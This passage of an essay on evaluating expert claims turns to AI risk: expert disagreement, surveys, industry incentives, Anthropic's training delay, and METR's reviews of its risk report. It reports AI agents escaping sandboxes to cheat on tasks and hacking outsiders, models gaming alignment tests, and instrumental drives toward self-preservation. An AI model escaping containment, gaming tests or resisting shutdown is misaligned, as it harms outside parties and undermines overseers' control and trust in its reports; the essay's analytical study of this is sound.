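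Huang compared them with scientists who ranked one another in the same way but formed their opinions only from their own tosses. The scientists who listened to the best predictors were less accurate on average. The number of colleagues who relied on a scientist also became a much worse guide to that scientist's accuracy. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records by luck, and others adopted their mistaken opinions. After that, everyone held similar views and made similar predictions, so it was hard to tell them apart even by their long records.

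Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone, and a little when half of them chose colleagues at random. Huang notes that another model, in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult, had much more encouraging results. Her own model is a stronger warning about reputation than about track records, because scientists who follow an early success change what the field believes, while a listener who checks a long list of old predictions doesn't change them.

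### Honesty and response to criticism

Anderson also wants listeners to judge whether experts are honest and whether they respond to opposing evidence and arguments. In Grundmann's summary, her signs of dishonesty include using fraudulent methods, misrepresenting opponents, picking only favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. He treats these as reasons not to follow even a competent expert. The absence of these signs is little reason to trust an expert, because incompetent people can be honest.

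Some of these signs are much easier to check than the expert's science. A novice can't easily find out whether a speaker chose only favourable studies, but can often look up an opponent's article to see whether the speaker described it fairly. Van Eck and colleagues found false statements in which writers quoted real experts out of context, and a reader could catch some of these by finding the original interview.

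Responsiveness to critics is harder to judge. An expert who answers critics at length may only be repeating the same argument, and one who ignores them may think they don't deserve an answer. The most useful sign is a specific correction, in which the expert says what was wrong and changes the conclusion, or their confidence in it, to match. Such a correction is harder to fake than politeness because the expert usually loses something by making it.

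### Does judging experts take expertise?

Levy accepts that these are appropriate signs of a reliable expert and that people use them, but he argues that novices can't apply them well enough to settle a serious dispute. They would have to know how much scientists in a field should rely on each other, which incentives distort their work, and which successes are relevant. Those are questions for experts, and a novice who tries to answer them is much like a physicist making claims about virology, and at least as likely to be wrong.

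Levy thinks people use the signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities trusts the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts a rival institute trusts its fellows. Viewers of Fox News and readers of The New York Times both respond sensibly when their outlet introduces someone as an expert. If one group ends up with worse beliefs, he thinks it is usually because they started with worse sources, not because they forgot to check credentials. He would rather make reliable sources more visible and better trusted than coach listeners.

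Grundmann thinks novices should treat accepted members of the scientific community as at least minimally competent and follow the consensus among them. They should stop if they learn that the field has excluded dissenters or tolerated fraud, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics with the state's support. This advice is sensible, but it won't persuade someone who already believes that science is corrupt, so Levy seems right that there is no neutral place to start.

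Levy's argument is weaker against more modest uses of the same signs. A listener who finds that a speaker has misquoted a source has learned something important without deciding who is right about vaccines. A listener can also find both sides unconvincing and remain unsure. Levy accepts that reminding people to check credentials, funding and the views of other experts sometimes helps.

He also suggests that when track records are easy to read, people have usually already used them to settle the dispute. That seems too optimistic about audiences. Tetlock's famous experts stayed famous, and in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, hearing a confident adviser made people less interested in paying to see the adviser's record. There are probably many useful records that nobody has looked at.

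### Refusing to be persuaded

Another response is to give arguments less weight. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. Alexander found the books convincing, then found the critics just as convincing, and then the replies to the critics. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and decided to believe the professors whatever anyone argued.

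The name comes from psychological experiments in which animals that couldn't escape electric shocks stopped trying, even when escape became possible. Alexander recommends that people similarly stop trying to judge arguments they can't refute but have no reliable way to evaluate. If false arguments in a subject convince someone as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the agreement of the guru's disciple. He applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

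This policy protects people from clever cranks, but it also makes them ignore good arguments. Someone who followed it strictly in early 2020 would have dismissed Zeynep Tufekci's case for masks until the health authorities accepted it. The policy also depends on already having good beliefs, since an admirer of Robert Malone could use it to ignore all his critics.

Refusing to be swayed by any argument makes sense only for someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones at all. If a listener finds 90% of sound arguments convincing and 60% of unsound ones, a sound argument is 1.5 times as likely to convince them, so finding an argument convincing should change their mind a little. How readily they act on it should also depend on the harm if it is wrong. Wearing a mask for a few weeks would do little harm, whereas giving up chemotherapy for vitamin C could be fatal. A person can also investigate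 an argument, or ask a specialist about it, long before acting on it.

### Four things to check

A novice who wants to investigate can start with these four steps. In 1960, a reader of Fisher's pamphlet on smoking could have taken all four with access to a good library.

1. **Find a checkable statement that the argument depends on, and check it.** Fisher had dismissed the studies of smoking as repetitions of one another. A reader didn't need statistics to look up how researchers had done them and see that the methods differed.
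2. **Look for the missing comparison.** It may be the size of the risk to begin with, the number of other studies, or a larger effect in the same data. Fisher's table on inhaling, for example, also showed the much larger effect of how many cigarettes people smoked.
3. **Read the strongest informed critic.** This should be someone who works on the subject and deals with the actual claim, rather than the speaker's loudest opponent. For Fisher's argument, the 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues was a good choice. The next thing to look for is whether the speaker has answered.
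4. **Ask what would change the speaker's mind.** Fisher had named a finding that he thought would defeat his opponents' theory, so a reader could have asked which finding would defeat his own. A good answer names a result that somebody could actually obtain within a few years. It is worth writing the answer down, because speakers sometimes ask for more once the result arrives.

A claim that fails one of these steps may still be true. The listener should give the speaker's argument less weight, but shouldn't adopt the opposite view just because the argument was bad.

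## Who is an expert on the risks of AI?

In 1960 it was fairly clear who was qualified to answer Fisher, because some people studied the causes of disease for a living. No single profession has the same standing on AI risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

Take the claim that an AI system will escape human control within ten years and kill a great many people. Anyone who wants to assess it has to answer at least six questions, each from a different field:

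- **Machine learning:** can the current way of training programs on data produce systems far more capable than people?
- **The theory of goal-directed systems:** would they pursue aims nobody intended, and resist attempts to stop them?
- **Security:** could they break out of the computers that hold them?
- **Economics:** would competing companies release them anyway?
- **Politics:** would governments step in, and would they cooperate?
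- **Forecasting:** how well can anybody predict such things ten years ahead?

This question is hybridised in Ballantyne's sense, so almost anyone who answers it confidently is trespassing on some field outside their expertise. Someone who builds neural networks knows a lot about the first question and may know very little about the fifth.

### Three winners of the same prize

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. They won it for work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. They now disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

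In Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to make sure it stays under control, according to Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He compared supervising it to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". Bengio said in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He gave a similar warning two months later, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

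LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline slightly misapplies "zero concerns", which in the article is his reaction to recent incidents in which AI agents ran out of control. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives his reasons. He thinks that current AI isn't clever enough to control people and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also expects progress to come gradually in many areas, so that no all-powerful system can suddenly appear.

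LeCun and Bengio even describe recent events differently. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun says such agents are "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Bengio told the Security Council in September that AI agents had recently acted "against instructions", escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and launched cyberattacks, according to his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*.

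Both could be partly right. An agent told to finish a task and stay in its sandbox can finish the task by leaving the sandbox. Judging how much the sandbox was to blame takes security investigators with access to the records, and having done prize-winning work on deep learning doesn't help much with that.

Hinton and Bengio don't count as two independent opinions against one, because they wrote a joint article on extreme AI risks for Science in 2024. There are also other eminent sceptics, such as Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and that many of the worried young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers" but come from philosophy or the humanities. Their background is a reason to doubt their views on engineering, but only some of the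 questions about AI risk are engineering questions, and the criticism doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio.

### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined whether some experts dismiss the danger because they haven't heard the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students.

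Respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. A system that runs a factory and one that searches for new drugs would both do better with more computing power, and neither can finish its job if somebody switches it off. So both might try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave them those aims.

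Field's results show that 63% of the experts had never heard of this idea or had *only* heard of it. The other 37% must have known at least a little about it, including the 21% who knew it well or fairly well. The results therefore don't support the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it. Some experts must also have accepted the idea without recognising its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

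About 77% of survey respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). Agreeing doesn't require thinking a catastrophe is likely, since aircraft engineers should be concerned about crashes however rare they are. 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A campaigner on either side could quote only the figure that suits them without saying anything false.

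The least concerned respondents also tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that sceptics' views may reflect unfamiliarity with the research more than disagreement with it.

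But the fear may come before the knowledge, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about the danger, learn the vocabulary and look for a job in the field. Believers in astrology know far more astrological terms than sceptics do, but this doesn't show that studying astrology would persuade the sceptics.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. This is a weak link, though Field calls it strong in his conclusion. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the differences in opinion.

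A handful of people might have produced most of the correlation. Only 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, which is about ten people at most. Every average that Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven rated the statements. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. Suppose they also scored one and a half standard deviations above everyone else on familiarity, which is a guess. That alone would create a correlation of roughly −0.17, even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among the other respondents.

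Field also ran a small experiment relevant to the two explanations. He gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a good argument should have changed them more. But five minutes of reading doesn't teach people much, and only 87 people got that far. Both explanations are probably partly true, and a survey taken at one time can't show how much each contributes.

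### Asking thousands of researchers

In 2023, the organisation AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at major conferences and in journals. It asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

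O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking AI researchers to estimate the chance of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Writing machine learning papers doesn't give people practice at predicting extinction, and asking them for a number hides how unsure they are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, so its questions may have steered respondents towards that risk.

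This is a good objection to quoting the 40% as a finding about the world, but it applies just as much to LeCun. If researchers have no special knowledge that the chance is above 10%, he has none that it is close to zero.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues offer this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

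The 3% depends on how they grouped the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). If nobody appears in two categories, the four add up to 10.4%, which is nearly as much as the most common single worry. Some people in the other three categories may not have had a catastrophe in mind, so the true figure is probably between 3.4% and 10.4%.

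People who name a different worry may still think extinction is possible. Someone might give it a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys asked different questions, so neither result refutes the other.

### Asking people who study the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues instead recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked or published on AI's risks and governance, including policy specialists as well as technical researchers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Because nobody knows who wrote which answer, the experts can't give one more weight because its author is famous. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people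 completed them all.

For each of 24 risks, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

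| Risk | Severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The first five risks are practically tied, so the ranking means little. No more than 27% of participants put any one risk among their top three worries. The panel estimated the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) at about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them.

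In these figures, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A newspaper that reported "experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe" would be quoting a real number, but most of its readers would picture something far worse than a $100 billion loss. In earlier tournaments, where a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people, forecasters put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

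The panel was also partly self-selected. People could nominate themselves, and they rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues admit that such a group may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of choosing whom to survey. A survey of everyone who publishes on AI includes many people who have never studied its dangers, but limiting it to those who have favours people who thought the dangers worth studying. Anyone who hears that "experts believe" something about AI risk should therefore find out who counted as an expert and exactly what they were asked.

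### What a prize or a post supports

A Turing Award is good evidence that someone understands how neural networks learn. It therefore gives some weight to Hinton's statement that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control, since this is largely a claim about the state of research in and around his field. A critic could refute it by producing a method that works. LeCun's views on what present systems can do are also within his field, and people can check them against how the systems perform.

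The award is much less useful for judging claims that also depend on other fields. Whether nuclear-style controls would work for AI, as Bengio hopes, depends on how states behave. LeCun says that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, but that depends on somebody writing the standards and making companies follow them.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He told the Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His background is unusually relevant because he has worked on getting AI to do what people want. But the three-year timeline is a forecast, and it needs supporting reasons beyond his background.

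Nobody's credentials can support an exact probability of extinction. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who has put it below 1%. Both estimates are opinions rather than findings of computer science, and listeners shouldn't treat them as findings just because they come from computer scientists.

A job at an AI company, unlike a prize, lets someone see systems and discussions that outsiders can't. Forlini describes a widely read post in which Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that employees there "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His jobs make him a good witness to what his former colleagues think. A listener would have to ask for their reasons to find out whether they are right. Some of those reasons will concern economics or politics,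 where working at an AI company gives them no special authority.

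## Who gains from confident claims about AI risk?

People who work at AI companies know things outsiders don't, but their salaries and the value of their shares also depend on what the public believes about AI. Critics accuse the companies of hiding or exaggerating AI's dangers, and accuse rich donors of funding the alarm. For all three accusations, the evidence about money is much better than the evidence about motives.

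### Are companies manufacturing doubt?

In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that AI companies could easily copy the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." AI companies do much of the AI safety research themselves, and they have become more secretive about their work since 2020. When someone proposes a rule, opponents can object that nobody has proved the harm, even though the companies hold much of the evidence that might prove it.

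Naomi Oreskes, co-author of *Merchants of Doubt*, draws a similar lesson for AI in *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* on how industries exploit uncertainty about their products.

Hiscott's best evidence concerns funding. A 2020 study of a few prestigious universities found that 88% of faculty in AI and 97% of those in ethics had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. A single grant or job many years earlier could count, and the figures don't show what these people think about AI's dangers. Hiscott also has no internal documents showing that an AI company planned to mislead people, like those from the tobacco industry.

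*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) found "only hints" that AI companies were exploiting doubt about superintelligence. But Baum also argued that year that such doubt would be unusually easy to exploit. Many of the people who know most about AI are building it, whereas doctors outside the tobacco industry studied the harm from cigarettes. Most sceptics also seemed sincere and had no obvious ties to industry, which would make them more persuasive than hired experts, and a company would only have to publicise what they already say.

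People who ask for more evidence reply that early rules would hold back a useful technology to prevent harms that may never happen. Academic sceptics can add that their doubts predate the industry's money. AI researchers made grand predictions in the field's early decades and lost funding when these failed, so many became wary of talk about superhuman machines. They may be protecting their field's reputation, but that doesn't mean they are acting on the companies' behalf.

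The comparison with tobacco is weakest where AI company leaders themselves warn of catastrophe. Hiscott acknowledges this, but mentions the cynical explanation that these leaders want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem.

### Are companies advertising their own danger?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, accuses AI executives of drawing attention to future harm, whereas tobacco companies asked for more evidence of present harm. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies want people to look at the threat to humanity and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

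James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that anyone who warns that a product could end the world is also advertising how powerful it is. This helps companies justify enormous investments and makes the people who build the product seem indispensable to governments. Meanwhile, politicians spend less time on problems such as the algorithms that track warehouse workers' movements.

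Kayser-Bril relies mostly on the timing of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken the Act.

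These events are public, but the motive behind them is a guess. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a strategy, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message worked. ChatGPT's release a few months before the letter is a simpler explanation for the timing, because it changed many people's minds about what AI could do. Someone who sincerely wanted everyone to pause might also refuse to pause alone.

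O'Sullivan's own examples also weaken the argument that the warnings kept regulators away. He notes that a US executive order placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, and that the AI Act has a section on the risks of such models. Fear of future AI therefore led to new rules for some of the companies accused of spreading that fear. He could still be right that protections for workers have fallen behind, whether or not anyone intended that.

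AlgorithmWatch has also made a more moderate argument, which doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing systems urgently need governing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that the company has warned the public and argued for regulation even when this "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. He believes a careful company can succeed commercially and push its competitors to be more careful too. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown. He thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according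 to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

### Are donors paying for alarm?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. By her count, the donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, has given by far the most.

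The funding is well documented, and O'Sullivan, who distrusts the companies far more than Sacks does, also thinks it helped these ideas spread. But Sacks is misleading when he calls all of the billion dollars "propaganda money", because it includes funding for technical research as well as campaigning. The sum is also small compared with the industry's resources. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic alone was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August 2026.

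Sacks argued that the money changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show what effect the donations had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise.

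Open Philanthropy replied that AI could do enormous good but also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Adelstein called the groups fragmented and said that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The idea is also much older than the donations. O'Sullivan traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann. A colleague recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of machines that would one day improve their own design.

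### Why an interest doesn't settle the argument

A company that sells smoke alarms makes more money when people are afraid of fire, but houses still burn down. Finding out how often requires records of fires, not the company's accounts. Similarly, we can't infer from Amodei's shares that AI is safe, or from Sacks's investments that it's dangerous.

A smoke-alarm company's interest in selling alarms affects which fires appear in its brochure. Every photograph may be real, but the company will probably choose the worst fires. The brochure is therefore good evidence that such fires happen but poor evidence of how common they are.

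Reports by AI companies are selective too. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, who admitted that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Campaigners for a pause can also pick the most frightening experiments, and sceptics can pick AI's silliest mistakes.

### What each accusation predicts

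Baum noticed that a company hoping to avoid regulation might either deny the danger or express concern about it to look responsible. But if critics treat denial as a cover-up and warnings as advertising, nothing a company says can count in its favour, and their accusation is as hard to test as Lowell's theory of Mars. The table lists some evidence that would help test such accusations.

| Accusation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
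|---|---|---|
| Companies manufacture doubt | Their private findings are more alarming than their public ones | They publish results that damage their own products |
| Companies exaggerate danger | They warn about the distant future but resist binding rules now | They accept rules or losses that a company seeking only publicity would avoid |
| Donors pay for alarm | Researchers become more worried after getting the money, or donors drop those with reassuring results | Equally informed researchers without the money are just as worried |

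Anthropic's record contains evidence on both sides. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's warnings. Anthropic had dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. It had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. After incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders, it had written to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, though it later walked back the letter.

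The letter shows that the same company can sound alarmed about future AI and reassuring about its own products. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, but he defended dropping the promise, saying the company needed flexibility.

He replied with his own list of actions that had cost the company money, including supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. A reader needs both lists because each man chose examples that supported his own argument.

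### How much did a six-week delay cost?

Actions can be better evidence of sincerity than words, because a company that only wants to look careful can issue a warning as easily as one that means it. Suppose a sincere company would delay its next model 60% of the time, and a pretender would do so 20% of the time. A delay is then three times as likely from a sincere company, so a listener who started at even odds should now think there is a 75% chance that the company is sincere. If delaying were so easy that a pretender would do it 50% of the time, that chance should rise only to about 55%.

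People could apply this test to an announcement from Anthropic in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

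He adds that no incident prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than the two-week training pause that OpenAI described in August. That pause came after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, when even a company that cared only about its reputation might have paused.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, was less impressed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the median effect is to delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short partly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is on hold.

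Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this seemingly smaller step to have more effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it would apply to each new model. The group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

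The two-to-three-day estimate measures how much the public gains from the delay, which may differ from what Anthropic loses. A company could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if the delay hardly changed when dangerous AI arrived. So the estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay makes people much safer, but a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic was sincere.

Outsiders can't easily work out how much Anthropic lost by delaying training. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. New shareholders might have punished the company for falling behind, or they might have liked the publicity. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,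 had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

The delay is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings, but not that the warnings are right. People also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, as Percival Lowell did when he built an observatory to study what he thought were canals on Mars.

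### What an outside check can add

A reviewer can sometimes see what a company left out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing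 from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the most important part, which is why the models were judged safe. If it was mainly because they couldn't do much harm, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. It would last longer if it rested on good safeguards.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Models may score well on alignment tests because they learned to game the tests during training.

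Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants METR. The social ties are a reason to give less weight to METR's agreement with Anthropic, but they make its criticisms more credible, because people with friends at the company have less reason to publish them.

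METR saw much more evidence for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its readers did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers can see that METR disagreed with the company about the threshold, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

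## How do confident arguments about AI hold up when taken apart?

METR's readers couldn't see most of the evidence behind its reviews, but many other arguments about AI are public, so anyone can look for the flawed step. Two prominent arguments, one from Yann LeCun and one from a team at Apple, made AI look weaker than its admirers believed. Two others, one from the forecasters behind "AI 2027" and one from a team at the MIT Sloan School of Management, made it look more powerful or more dangerous.

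### Do small errors doom language models?

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. LeCun argued in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, that this makes long answers hopeless. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. His slide then gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct:

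P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that language models that generate text one token at a time "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

People believed this for understandable reasons. LeCun's Turing Award gave him authority, the algebra is correct, and the formula seems to explain why chatbots make things up, which anyone who has used one has seen them do.

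Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and a text that goes wrong never recovers. LeCun's Harvard slides don't mention the second assumption, though he may have done so aloud. He knew about it. In an interview the same month, he called independence "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

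The result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If the 1% average error rate comes from one text in a hundred that is wrong throughout, while the other 99 are perfect, then 99% of 100-token texts are flawless, compared with 37% if errors are independent. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens have a different error rate from the rest. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each had a 1% chance of error and the others had none, the answer would be correct 82% of the time.

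The formula can also be too optimistic, because a mistake that stays in the text may lead the model into further mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) suggests this with a rough equation not fitted to data. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) reasonably calls this kind of formula an "intuition pump" rather than a precise bound.

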